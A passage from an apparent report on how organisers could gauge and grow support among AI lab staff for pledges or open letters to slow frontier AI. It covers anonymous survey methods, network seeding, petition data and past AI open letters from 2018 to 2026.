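An organiser also can't infer who wants to slow AI down from who is worried about it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers an online survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted developers to slow work on the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping, probably from the same survey with the two answers combined. Only 29% expected AI to have a negative effect on humanity in the long run,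 so at least a tenth of respondents wanted a slowdown without expecting a bad outcome. An organiser who approached only pessimists would miss them. With 103 respondents, the margin of error is nearly ten points, not counting any bias from who chose to answer.

Evidence about laboratory staff is even thinner. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews are more useful for explaining why worried people don't act. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, but said he stays because he believes his work directly reduces the risk. He signed the July letter,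 but a pledge to stop work would mean giving up what he sees as his best way of helping.

A survey for a pledge should show people the exact text and ask whether they would sign it. It should also ask how many colleagues would have to sign first, with options such as none, 50, 200 and 500, because the answers give a rough version of Granovetter's threshold curve. Saying you would sign is easier than signing, so the survey will probably overestimate how many people would sign.

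Whoever runs the survey also has to check that respondents work at the company without revealing who they are. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* concludes that there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address. It suggests running the survey with a university or research organisation that can put the plan through ethical review. An outside partner would probably also make people more willing to reply.

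### Questions that hide each person's answer

Some survey methods let researchers estimate how many people agree without knowing what any one person thinks. These methods are much less precise than asking directly, so they are worth using only if fear would badly distort the answers to a direct question.

In a list experiment, the researcher divides respondents at random into two groups. People in one group see four harmless statements, such as "I would like to work from home more often", and report only how many they agree with. The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would support a pause in training new models." The estimate is

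share who agree with the sensitive statement = average count with it − average count without it.

If the averages are 2.25 and 1.90, about 35% agree with the sensitive statement. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.124, or about 12 points, so the true share could be from 23% to 47%. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of error of three points. On average, the list experiment is more accurate only if fear shifts the direct answers by more than about six points.

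The margin of error is wider for a single company. If a tenth of Anthropic's 5,567 listed staff replied, each group would have 278 people and the margin would be 17 points. The researcher can recover some precision by using two different lists, showing each group the sensitive statement on only one of them, and averaging the results. With 500 people in each group, this cuts the margin to about nine points if people's answers to the two lists are unrelated.

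The method's main bias comes from people who agree with all five statements. Answering "five" would reveal their view, so they may say "four" instead. The researcher can reduce this bias by choosing harmless statements so that few people agree with all of them.

*Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used list experiments to test whether Russians were exaggerating their support for Putin. His approval was above 85% when people were asked directly in early 2015, and about 80% in the list experiments. Fear was therefore hiding much less opposition than many outsiders suspected, and the researchers thought that part of the gap might come from the method itself. An organiser may likewise find that most colleagues who seem indifferent to a pledge really are indifferent.

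Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, uses chance to protect each answer. Each respondent privately rolls a ten-sided die. On a roll of one to seven, they say whether "I support the pledge" is true of them. On eight to ten, they say whether "I do not support the pledge" is true. Only the respondent knows which statement they answered, so a "yes" could mean either view. If p is the probability of getting the first statement and y is the share who say yes, then

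share who support the pledge = (y − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

With p = 0.7 and 46% saying yes, the estimate is (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 40%. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is nearly eight percentage points, compared with three for a direct question.

The protection is only partial. In this example, 61% of the people who said yes support the pledge, compared with 22% of those who said no. A manager who got hold of the answers could not be certain about anyone but would know whom to suspect. Cautious people may sense this and say no whatever they roll. If a random 10% of respondents did so, the share saying yes would fall to 41.4% and estimated support to 28.5%, missing more than a quarter of the supporters.

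Indirect survey methods have done well in at least one test against a known answer. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (2016), Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion measure, then compared the results with the official count. Direct questions substantially understated the vote against the measure. Indirect methods came much closer, and randomised response was among the most accurate. This result may not carry over to engineers, because they would be answering about a plan that their employer might oppose, whereas the voters were telling strangers about a past secret ballot.

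### Inferring the total from two letters

When two letters have circulated among the same people, their overlap gives a rough estimate without another survey. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. If n₁ people signed one letter, n₂ signed the other and m signed both, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m.

With 400 signatories on the first letter, 300 on the second, and 60 on both, the estimated total is 2,000. The 60 who signed both are 20% of the second letter's signatories. If those 300 people are typical of all potential signatories, then 20% of all potential signatories signed the first letter, and 400 is 20% of 2,000.

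People who sign one letter usually aren't typical of all potential signatories, because some activists sign most letters. Suppose there are 4,000 potential signatories, including 100 activists who each have a 63% chance of signing any letter. On average, 63 activists sign each letter and 40 sign both. The other 3,900 people add 337 signatures to the first letter and 237 to the second, with about 20 people signing both. The letters then have 400 and 300 signatures with an overlap of 60, so the estimate is 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000, half the true number. The estimate will be too high if one letter appeals mainly to safety teams and the other to engineers worried about military work, because few people will sign both.

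Anonymous entries make matching harder but don't always distort the estimate. If half the people on each list withhold their names at random, 200 and 150 names remain, with about 15 in common, and 200 × 150 / 15 is still 2,000. If the same cautious people withhold their names both times, the lists have 30 names in common and the estimate drops to 1,000.

The February and July letters could support a calculation of this kind for Google and OpenAI, whose staff could sign both letters. The calculation would have to account for the letters asking for different things and for people joining and leaving the companies between them. It would estimate only the number of people willing to sign a letter, who may be a small fraction of those who agree.

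### Asking people about their colleagues

A respondent who won't discuss their own views may be willing to say how many of their colleagues share a view, without naming them. The anthropologist H. Russell Bernard and his colleagues developed this approach, called network scale-up, after the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City, when they wanted to estimate the death toll by asking people how many of the victims they had known. Researchers later used it for groups that surveys struggle to reach, such as people who inject drugs. The calculation is

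estimated total = size of the population × (sympathisers whom respondents know / all colleagues whom respondents know).

Suppose 100 respondents in a company of 2,000 people know 40 colleagues each. That makes 4,000 colleagues, counting each person once for every respondent who knows them. If the respondents identify 480 of the 4,000 as sympathisers, the estimate is 12% of the company, or 240 people.

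Respondents can report only what they know, which biases the estimate downward. If sympathisers have told 40% of the colleagues who know them, the true share is 12% / 0.4 = 30%, or 600 people. Respondents also know their own teams best, so a sample drawn mainly from safety researchers would report far too many sympathisers. The organiser needs respondents from every department, roughly in proportion to its size.

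Comparing the method's estimate with an anonymous survey can show how much agreement is hidden, although the method itself is bad at counting people who hide their views. If the survey finds that 30% of staff agree but colleagues can identify only 12% of staff as agreeing, most agreement is hidden. If both figures are 12%, the organiser probably has few hidden supporters to find.

### Measuring misperception, and correcting it

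To find pluralistic ignorance, a survey has to ask people for their own view and then have them guess everyone else's. The second question should have a checkable answer, such as "Out of 100 people taking this survey, how many do you think agreed with the last statement?" A small prize for the closest guess gives people a reason to think about their answer. The misperception is the average guess minus the percentage who actually agreed.

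A gap between measured support and people's guesses doesn't always mean that they have misjudged their colleagues. Someone with no idea may guess about 50%, which makes any very popular view look underestimated. The survey may also have attracted too many sympathisers. If only 30% of staff replied, 60% of them agreed, and everyone guessed 40%, the survey would suggest that people underestimate support. But the guesses would be right for the whole company if about 31% of those who did not reply also agreed. Before announcing that most staff secretly support a pledge, an organiser should check whether early and late respondents differ, or follow up a random sample of those who did not reply.

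Correcting a misperception can change behaviour where the misperception is real. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) studied 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where custom gave husbands the final say on whether their wives worked. In an anonymous survey, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average they guessed that only 63% of the others in their session would agree. The men in each session came from the same area, so many were guessing about neighbours and acquaintances.

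The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true share in their session. Every man could either take a gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told the true share, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home and 6% had been to an interview, compared with 6% and 1% of the other wives. The study did not find a clear increase in the number of wives who had jobs.

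People misjudge one another by a similar amount on climate change. Andre, Boneva and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024). They found that 69% were willing to give 1% of their income each month to fight global warming, but respondents guessed on average that 43% of people in their country would be.

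*Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (2024), by the same group, tested the effect of correcting such misperceptions in the United States. Participants divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity. Telling them how many Americans try to fight global warming, or think that people should, raised the average donation by a few per cent of the $450. The effect was strongest among people sceptical about climate change.

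Other corrections have achieved less. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025), Geiger, Köhler and colleagues told people in 11 countries how many of their fellow citizens shared the mainstream view of climate change. This slightly increased people's willingness to voice their opinion, but made almost no difference to what else they were willing to do. Voicing an opinion is a large part of what a pledge organiser wants, but a slight increase would not add many signatories.

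News of wide support can even discourage people from joining. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues asked students before a democracy march in Hong Kong whether they planned to go and how many others they expected to go. They then told some of the students how many others were planning to go. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to march, perhaps because they felt they weren't needed.

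The Saudi result is probably the most encouraging for an organiser, because the information was local and almost everyone turned out to agree. But the men could sign up without their neighbours finding out, and nobody could fire them for it. Publishing a figure like 87% would probably achieve less in a laboratory where people stay quiet because they fear their manager.

### From sympathisers to likely signatories

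People who agree with the pledge become signatories only if they also see it in time, are willing to sign it and complete the verification. To forecast the number of signatories, the organiser can give agreement and each later step a low and a high value, then multiply the low values together and the high values together. The ranges here are invented examples for a laboratory with 2,000 technical staff.

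| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the text | 25% | 50% |
| Of those, see it in time | 60% | 90% |
| Of those, are willing to sign | 10% | 30% |
| Of those, complete verification | 80% | 95% |
| Resulting signatories | 24 | 257 |

The results range from 1% to 13% of staff. The shares of staff who signed the July letter at the three companies fall within that range, but the share who would sign a pledge to stop work would probably be near the bottom of it or below.

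The four steps are unlikely to all go badly or all go well. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are unrelated, the 90% range for the total is roughly 40 to 155. But the errors may well be related. A hostile employer would make people less willing to sign the pledge and to share it with colleagues, which would make a very low total more likely.

Most of the uncertainty is about willingness to sign. Even if the organiser knew that exactly 35% of staff agreed, the range for the total would narrow only to about 43 to 142. Before paying for an elaborate survey, the organiser could show the text privately to 30 known sympathisers from different teams and ask them to sign. Those who refuse can say why, and some of their reasons will be unrelated to the pledge's merits. For example, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* points out that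 workers on a US H-1B work visa who lose their jobs have 60 days to find a new sponsor. For them, legal help or a promise of another job might matter more than how many colleagues agree.

Willingness to sign also depends on how many other signatories people expect. Suppose 700 sympathisers have seen the pledge, and a survey finds that 5% would sign whatever others did, 20% would sign if they expected at least 100 signatures, and 45% would sign if they expected at least 300. Those answers are consistent with a final count of 35, 140 or 315. If people expect few signatures, the count stops at 35, but it could reach 315 if someone they trusted certified that 300 colleagues had already signed in private.

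## Choosing between an open drive and targeted recruitment

An organiser can send the pledge to everyone eligible and accept whoever signs (an open drive), or privately approach selected people (targeted recruitment). Which works better depends partly on how signing spreads, because one extra signature may lead to hundreds more in one workplace and none in another.

### The case for each

An open drive reaches sympathisers the organiser has never met. Suppose 350 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers agree with a pledge, and the organiser knows 40 of them. If 40% of those 40 sign when asked in person, the organiser gets 16 signatures. An email that reaches 80% of the 350 and persuades 10% of its readers gets 28, with far less work. These rates are invented, but the personal requests would need a 70% success rate to match the email.

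Some of the 28 will probably work in departments where the organiser knows nobody, which makes the list more convincing to outsiders. Critics will find it harder to dismiss 30 people from 12 teams as a clique than 30 friends from one safety team. The drawback of an open appeal is that managers see it as soon as everyone else does, perhaps when it has only three names.

Targeted recruitment is worth the extra work when some signatures matter much more than others. For example, a respected engineer's name may persuade ten colleagues to sign, and a pledge to withhold work depends mainly on the few people who could delay a training run. The organiser can also address each person's worries in a private conversation. But organisers who choose whom to ask may keep choosing people like themselves.

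### Where 100 signatures go furthest

Suppose four laboratories each have 1,000 researchers, with the same participation thresholds as in the earlier example. Researchers consider only the signatures at their own laboratory. Signing has stalled at 200 in each, because the next group will sign only once 300 of their colleagues have. The organiser has time to personally persuade 100 more researchers to sign.

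| Where the organiser wins them | Laboratory A | Each of the other three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 25 in each laboratory | 225 | 225 | 900 |
| All 100 in laboratory A | 700 | 200 | 1,300 |

Recruiting all 100 signatories in laboratory A brings it to its tipping point of 300, and from there to 700 if the recruits were waiting for others to sign. Spreading the same effort evenly leaves every laboratory 75 signatories short of its tipping point.

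Concentrating recruitment in one laboratory helps only if it gets the laboratory past that point. Ninety more signatures in laboratory A would bring it to 290, still short, and the total to 890, the same total as 90 more signatures from anywhere else.

Organisers rarely know where the tipping point is. Suppose each laboratory has an independent one-in-four chance of needing only 25 more signatures to reach 700, and otherwise needs 100. Winning 25 in each gives an expected total of 1,375, compared with a certain 1,300 from winning all 100 in one. Winning 25 in one laboratory and waiting to see the result takes longer but raises the expected total to about 1,410. If that laboratory reaches 700, the organiser can try for 25 in each of the others. If it doesn't, another 75 signatures there will bring it to 700.

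The advantage of concentrating recruitment depends on people watching only their own colleagues. If the researchers were waiting for 30% or 35% of all 4,000 people to sign, the tipping point would be 1,200 signatures, and where the organiser collected the 100 signatures would make no difference.

A higher total may also achieve less than the organiser hopes. If more than half the names come from one company, outsiders could see the list as that company's campaign. If the pledge is to withhold work, the laboratory with 700 signatories may fall behind the other three.

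### When hearing from one person is enough

Researchers call it simple contagion when people act after hearing from one other person, and complex contagion when they need to hear from several. News usually spreads by simple contagion, but risky or demanding behaviour may spread only by complex contagion.

Suppose ten people in a 1,000-person laboratory sign first, and everyone has 20 close colleagues. If the ten signatories and everyone's close colleagues are scattered at random across the laboratory, about 180 other people will have at least one signatory among their close colleagues, but only about 15 will have two or more. Now suppose the ten all work in a department of 50 whose members work closely only with each other. Only the other 40 members will have a signatory among their close colleagues, but about 39 of them will have at least two. Scattering the early signatories is therefore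 better if people will sign as soon as one colleague mentions the pledge, while clustering them is better if people want two colleagues to go first.

In simple contagion, where one contact is enough to pass a message on, an organiser gains little by working out exactly whom to recruit first. *Just a Few Seeds More* (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, 2025) studied a standard model in which each newly informed person has one chance to pass a message to each contact. It compared the best possible choice of seeds, the people recruited at the start, with a slightly larger number chosen at random. Either the random seeds spread the message further, or even the best seeds did not spread it far. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Are Influencers Overrated?*, seven random seeds may reach roughly as many people as five ideal ones. Most people are connected, directly or through others,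 to someone who knows many people, so the message soon reaches these well-connected people.

This result is an average over large random networks, as *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) notes, so a particular company could be an exception. It also assumes that people talk often and have plenty of time, and an organiser who keeps a letter open for two days may not be able to count on either.

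### When people need several sources

Farmers in Malawi seem to have needed more than one source of information before adopting a new planting method. In *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021) worked with the government's agricultural advisers in 200 villages. In each village, the advisers trained two farmers in pit planting, a way of sowing maize in shallow pits that hold water. Almost nobody used the method before the training, though it raised yields by 44% for trained farmers who used it.

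The researchers asked villagers whom they consulted about farming, and used the answers to map each village's network. They then randomly assigned 50 villages to each of four ways of choosing the two farmers. In the first group, the advisers chose them as usual. In the second, the researchers ran a threshold model on the network map and picked the pair it predicted would spread the method best if farmers needed one source. In the third, they did the same but assumed farmers needed two sources. In the fourth, they used the two-source model but guessed who knew whom from where people lived.

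| How the two farmers were chosen | Their usual position in the network | Villages where anyone else adopted by year three | Adoption among other farmers in year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| By advisers | Moderately central | 54% | 7.5% |
| One-source model | One central, one not | 73% | 8% |
| Two-source model | Both central | 85% | 11% |
| Two-source model, using home locations | Close together, neither central | 73% | 9% |

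Training two central farmers cut the share of villages where nobody else adopted the method to about 15%, compared with 46% where advisers chose the farmers. The differences in the last column could be due to chance, partly because the third-year results cover only 141 villages. The difference was clearer a year earlier, with all 200 villages, when adoption was 7.4% with two central farmers and 3.8% with the advisers' choices.

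The trial is weaker evidence that two central farmers are better than one central and one outlying farmer, since chance could explain the gap between 85% and 73%. It shows that choosing farmers with a network map can do better than relying on local experts. But the researchers did not choose farmers at random in any village, so the trial does not directly test whether a few extra farmers chosen at random would have done as well.

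More direct evidence comes from comparing farmers who knew different numbers of trained farmers. Because the villages were assigned at random, the researchers could compare people in similar network positions whose contacts had or had not been trained. After a year, about 6% of farmers who knew neither trained farmer knew how to plant in pits. Knowing one trained farmer raised that share by 1.7 percentage points, and knowing both raised it by 6.2. In the second year, knowing one raised adoption by 1.2 points and knowing both raised it by 3.9, but that difference could be chance. The case for needing two sources is therefore stronger for learning the method than for adopting it.

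Beaman and colleagues suggest that farmers need several sources when each one tells them little. One neighbour's good harvest may be luck, but one person can reliably pass on the news that a firm is hiring. A researcher can learn from one colleague that a pledge exists, but one colleague who signed and kept their job is much weaker evidence that signing is safe. A risky pledge therefore probably spreads more like pit planting than like a job advertisement.

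Researchers disagree about which combination of sources is most persuasive. *Exercise contagion in a global social network* describes two theories. In one, people respond to the number of separate social groups their sources come from. In the other, they respond most to people with whom they share many contacts. The first favours recruiting in several of the groups a potential signatory belongs to, and the second favours recruiting within one close team.

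### Finding influential people without a map

Beaman and colleagues had to interview someone in more than 80% of households to draw their maps. Doing the same inside a company would be slow and conspicuous. In their simulations, about seven interviews per village achieved 84% to 90% of the benefit. The interviewer would ask a few randomly chosen villagers whom they often talked to about farming, and use the answers to find well-connected people.

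A still simpler method is to ask random people to name a friend, and then recruit the friend. People with many friends are more likely to be named, so the friends tend to have more contacts than the people who named them. Suppose a manager works with four people who don't work with each other. The five have 1.6 contacts each on average. But if you pick one of the five at random and then choose one of that person's contacts, the second person will have 3.4 contacts on average.

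Trials in Honduras support the method. In 2015 Kim and colleagues reported a trial in 32 villages, where they introduced multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water. Uptake of the vitamins was 12% higher when they started with friends named by randomly chosen villagers than when they started with randomly chosen villagers. Starting with the best-connected villagers did no better than choosing at random.

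Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments in isolated villages*, followed this with a trial among 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages. They offered a 22-month health education programme to a share of households that varied by village from none to all, choosing the households either at random or by asking random people to name friends. When they used named friends, a village needed fewer households in the programme to reach a given level of uptake. Across the 117 outcomes they measured, knowledge spread more easily than behaviour, and easy behaviours spread further than hard ones. Signing is a behaviour, so news of a pledge will probably spread further than signatures.

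The organiser could ask a dozen randomly chosen employees at a laboratory whose opinion they would want before signing something about AI safety, then approach the people they name. *Influence maximization under limited network information* proposes choosing the named friends with the most contacts. But the 2015 trial gives some reason to doubt that more connections are always better. Even someone who knows 200 colleagues is only one source for each of them.

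### Why the easiest recruits may add nothing

*The promise and the peril of using social influence* (Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, 2020) gives a reason to be cautious about the usual advice to start with known allies. Its example is female genital cutting, which some families continue partly because other families do. Campaigners hope that if they persuade some families to stop, others will follow.

In the model, families differ in how many others must stop before they do, and a campaign persuades a chosen share of them to stop regardless of what others do. If every family the campaign approaches agrees, approaching families at random leads to at least as much further change as approaching the most willing, and often more. Approaching the most resistant families leads to at least as much as approaching families at random. The most willing families would have stopped after only a few others did,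 so recruiting them leaves the most resistant to be persuaded by social influence.

The 1,000-researcher laboratory works in the same way. Suppose an organiser gets firm promises to sign from 100 people before the launch.

| Whom the organiser recruits | Final number of signatures |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 |
| The 100 people easiest to persuade | 200 |
| 100 people at random | About 280 |
| 100 of the people who need 300 others | 700 |
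| 100 people who would otherwise never sign | 800 |

The 100 easiest recruits are the 50 people who would sign whatever others did and the 50 who would sign once 40 others had. All of them would have signed anyway, so recruiting them adds no signatures. About 20 of a random 100 would also have signed anyway, and recruiting the other 80 leaves the total just short of the tipping point. The last two groups take the total to 300, and hundreds more follow.

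But resistant people are usually harder to recruit. Efferson and colleagues cite a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities, where the people most in favour of cutting were the least likely to respond to a campaign. When they added this pattern to the model, most of the advantage of choosing resistant families disappeared. An organiser with time for 150 conversations would get seven or eight signatures from committed opponents if one in 20 can be persuaded, but 100 from people waiting for 300 others to sign if two thirds can be persuaded.

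The best people to recruit are therefore probably those just beyond the point where signing is likely to stall. An anonymous survey of participation thresholds can show roughly how many there are, and private conversations can help identify them. In Andreoni's colour experiment, rewarding only the earliest movers often failed because it left these people out.

Allies still matter because a pledge can collapse if too many of the people willing to sign first miss the launch. They can also help write the text and talk to colleagues the organiser doesn't know. But an organiser who spends weeks persuading allies may mistake their signatures for growing support, when they would have signed anyway.

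The choice of target matters less when a group leans strongly one way. In the model, change spread whichever families the campaign chose if most were willing to stop at the start, and hardly spread at all if most were resistant. These results come from models, and Efferson and colleagues did not compare the three kinds of target in the field.

When families in the model mixed mainly with others who shared their views, choosing at random worked best, because it put some recruits in every cluster. Concentration did better in the four-laboratory example, probably because that campaign was smaller relative to its population. A small campaign in the model reached 10% of the population, while 100 signatures are 2.5% of the 4,000 researchers. With 400 recruits, or 10%, the organiser could recruit 100 in every laboratory and finish with 2,800 signatures.

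Group identity can also stop change from spreading. In 1956 a council of local leaders in Kenya's Meru district, whom many people saw as pawns of the colonial authorities, banned female genital cutting. Thousands of people defied the ban over the next three years, partly to assert their identity. A pledge could meet much milder resistance of this kind if employees at one company saw it as a rival's campaign. Recruiting a few early signatories at each company might prevent that, though it might also bring in fewer names than concentrating on one company.

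### What petitions show about open drives

Online petitions are open drives with unusually complete records, which include the petitions that failed. *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street* (Hale, Margetts and Yasseri, 2013) tracked 8,326 petitions on the British prime minister's website between 2009 and 2011. The government promised a reply to any petition with 500 signatures, and only 6% reached that number. Of the 534 that did, 230 reached it on the day they opened, and only 31 took more than 30 days.

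A later government site required 10,000 signatures for a reply and 100,000 for a possible debate in Parliament. In *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions*, Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2013) recorded hourly signature counts for 19,789 petitions. Half the petitions had only one signature, 0.7% reached 10,000 and 0.1% reached 100,000. Petitions that had 100,000 signatures after three months had averaged 3,000 in their first ten hours. The researchers concluded that a petition's fate was virtually settled after a day.

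Success was still rare a few years later. According to *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019), the site accepted 10,950 of the 31,173 petitions submitted during the 2015–2017 parliament. Of those accepted, 4.4% reached 10,000 signatures and 0.6% reached 100,000. The ten largest collected 30% of all signatures.

A fast start may predict success without causing it. A petition on a popular subject, or one with a large mailing list, would do well both on its first day and later. An organiser who delays the launch to arrange a burst of early signatures might therefore gain less than these figures suggest.

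The growth curves also differ from those a threshold model would usually produce. If people were waiting for others to sign, signatures would build up slowly and then rise quickly. Yasseri and colleagues found no slow phase in the successful petitions, even in the hourly data. They argue that signing was so easy, especially since the site did not show signatories' names, that many people were ready to sign at once and the main difficulty was reaching them.

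An AI letter that carries little risk for signatories is probably similar. Its organiser should try to reach everyone on the first day, and if signing then slows, the letter has probably run out of new readers. But if a pledge could get people fired, slow signing may mean that hundreds of sympathisers are waiting for each other.

A published target can also limit the total. On the prime minister's website, people seemed less eager to sign once a petition reached the target of 500 signatures, and on the later site few petitions grew much beyond 100,000. Some petitions gained more signatures after passing a target, mostly when the media noticed them. An organiser who needs 400 names should therefore not announce a target of 300.

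### Whether to show the running total

The records of both British sites show the effect of giving popular petitions more prominence, but they can't show what would happen if the number of signatures were hidden, because both sites always displayed it. In March 2012 the government added a list to the later site's home page of the six petitions with the most signatures in the past hour. *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data* (Hale, John and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before the change with the three months after.

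People signed about 9,500 times a day before the change and 9,300 after, a difference that could be due to chance. But the signatures became more concentrated on the most popular petitions. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.82 to 0.85, on a scale where 0 means every petition has the same number of signatures and a value close to 1 means one petition has them all. The petition at the top of the list gained between 4 and 11 more signatures an hour than the one in second place, after allowing for each petition's earlier growth.

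The list therefore moved signatures from less popular petitions to more popular ones without adding to the total. This could matter if several AI letters competed for the same signatories, but a company's staff will usually see only one at a time. For a single pledge, the result gives little reason to expect that displaying its popularity would attract more signatories.

The size of the displayed signature count probably matters more. Hale, John and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to sign a petition if they knew more than a million others had. A very small count can discourage people from signing, as faster feedback did in Andreoni's experiment.

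As a compromise between an open drive and targeted recruitment, an organiser could hide the total until it is large enough to encourage people. The White House's former petition site used a similar threshold, listing a petition publicly only once it had collected 150 signatures within 30 days (*The Message or the Messenger?*, 2017). The right number would depend on the group, since 50 signatures would look impressive in a laboratory of 200 people but discouraging in a company of 10,000.

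### A decision table

| | Open drive | Targeted recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Politicians, journalists or the public | Colleagues, or an employer who depends on particular staff |
| Size of the population | Thousands, most of them unknown to the organiser | A few hundred at most, or a larger group in which a few people matter most |
| Risk to signatories | Low, for example because the employer supports the text | High enough that people want trusted colleagues to sign first |
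| Whether one source persuades | Yes, people sign once they hear about it | No, people need to hear from several colleagues |

These considerations often conflict. A letter to the government from staff at several large companies suits an open drive, but the risk may be high at one company whose management opposes it. The organiser could first recruit privately there, concentrating on two or three departments, and then open the letter to staff at all the companies on the same day. If the signatories are to be companies, there are so few candidates that the organiser should approach each one directly.

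When the risk of signing is unclear, targeted recruitment is the safer way to begin. If signing turns out to be safe, the organiser has lost a few weeks and can still launch an open drive. Starting with an open drive may expose the first few signatories to their managers before the organiser learns that signing is dangerous, and the organiser can't undo that.

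## What AI open letters from 2018 to 2026 recruited, and what followed

Most of the evidence on what AI letters can achieve comes from seven cases. In six, the signatories expressed a view or made a request. In the seventh, the OpenAI staff who wrote to their board in November 2023 also threatened to leave, which makes their letter the closest to a pledge.

| Letter | What signatories wanted | Who could sign | Signatures | What followed within months |
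|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff on Project Maven, April 2018 | An end to Google's work on the project | Google employees | About 3,100, later 4,000 | Google decided not to renew the contract |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months without training models stronger than GPT-4 | Anyone | About 1,000, later over 30,000 | No leading laboratory paused |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing extinction risk | Experts and public figures | About 350 at launch | Governments gave the subject more attention, as they had already begun to do |
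| OpenAI staff, November 2023 | Sam Altman's return and a new board | OpenAI employees | About 500, then over 700 of 770 the same day | Altman returned within days |
| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Anyone | Over 50,000 that autumn, 134,015 by June 2026 | No government adopted the ban |
| *We Will Not Be Divided*, February 2026 | Refusal of two Pentagon demands | Google and OpenAI employees | About 225, then 666 by 28 February | OpenAI signed its own military deal |
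| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for tools to slow AI if necessary | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,134 at launch, 1,324 five days later | Companies delayed some training, and the president still opposed pacing |

The letter with 134,015 names in the table changed no policy, while one with about 700 brought back a chief executive. This doesn't show that a high count has little value, because the two letters asked different people for different things, and only the smaller one came with a threat.

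### When the employer had something to lose

In spring 2018 Google was helping the US military use AI to analyse drone footage. Employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war. They asked him to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. About 3,100 employees had signed by early April and 4,000 by mid-May, by which time around a dozen had resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract. A week later Google published principles that ruled out weapons work, a promise it dropped in 2025.

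The letter did not threaten resignations, but the resignations that occurred signaled that more employees might leave, and Google was competing for AI researchers who could easily find other jobs. Giving way also cost Google little, since the contract was initially worth about $9 million and its parent, Alphabet, had annual revenue of more than $100 billion. Managers had hoped the contract would lead to much larger military ones, so Google probably gave up more than $9 million, though still a small amount for a company of its size.

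OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on Friday 17 November 2023. By Monday morning about 500 of some 770 employees had signed a letter saying that they might join a new Microsoft unit under Altman unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. By that night more than 700 had signed, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed Altman. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to bring him back.

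The directors had refused to reinstate Altman over the weekend, before the letter appeared, so the signatures probably mattered. But investors were pressing for the same result, and Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone who left, which removed most of the risk of signing. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Few organisers can offer signatories another job on the same terms, and without such an offer, 90% of a workforce is unlikely to sign within a day.

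The OpenAI letter also had little to do with safety. Its signatories overruled a board whose legal duty was to OpenAI's mission, not to its investors. The letter shows how much power staff have when nearly all of them are ready to leave, but they can just as easily use that power to oppose a safety measure as to support one.

Google staff opposed military work again in 2026, but fewer signed than in 2018. In *We Will Not Be Divided*, employees of Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Early on, The Decoder counted nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google. By 28 February there were 93 from OpenAI and 573 from Google, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). About 4,000 Google employees had signed in 2018,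 when Alphabet had less than half as many employees as in 2026.

The signatories did not say what they would do if their leaders gave in. Refusing would also have been riskier for the companies than in 2018, because the government was threatening to punish those that did. According to the letter, the Pentagon had considered using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. OpenAI signed its military deal on the day the letter came out, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. The timing does not prove that OpenAI's leaders ignored the letter, since the signatories objected to two uses and not to all military work. Whether the signatories got any of what they wanted depends on the terms of the deal.

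In April more than 560 Google employees, including over 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior researchers, asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They argued that staff could not find out about harmful uses on networks cut off from the internet. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reports that Google was nevertheless close to a deal without the protections Anthropic had insisted on.

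### Two letters in one spring

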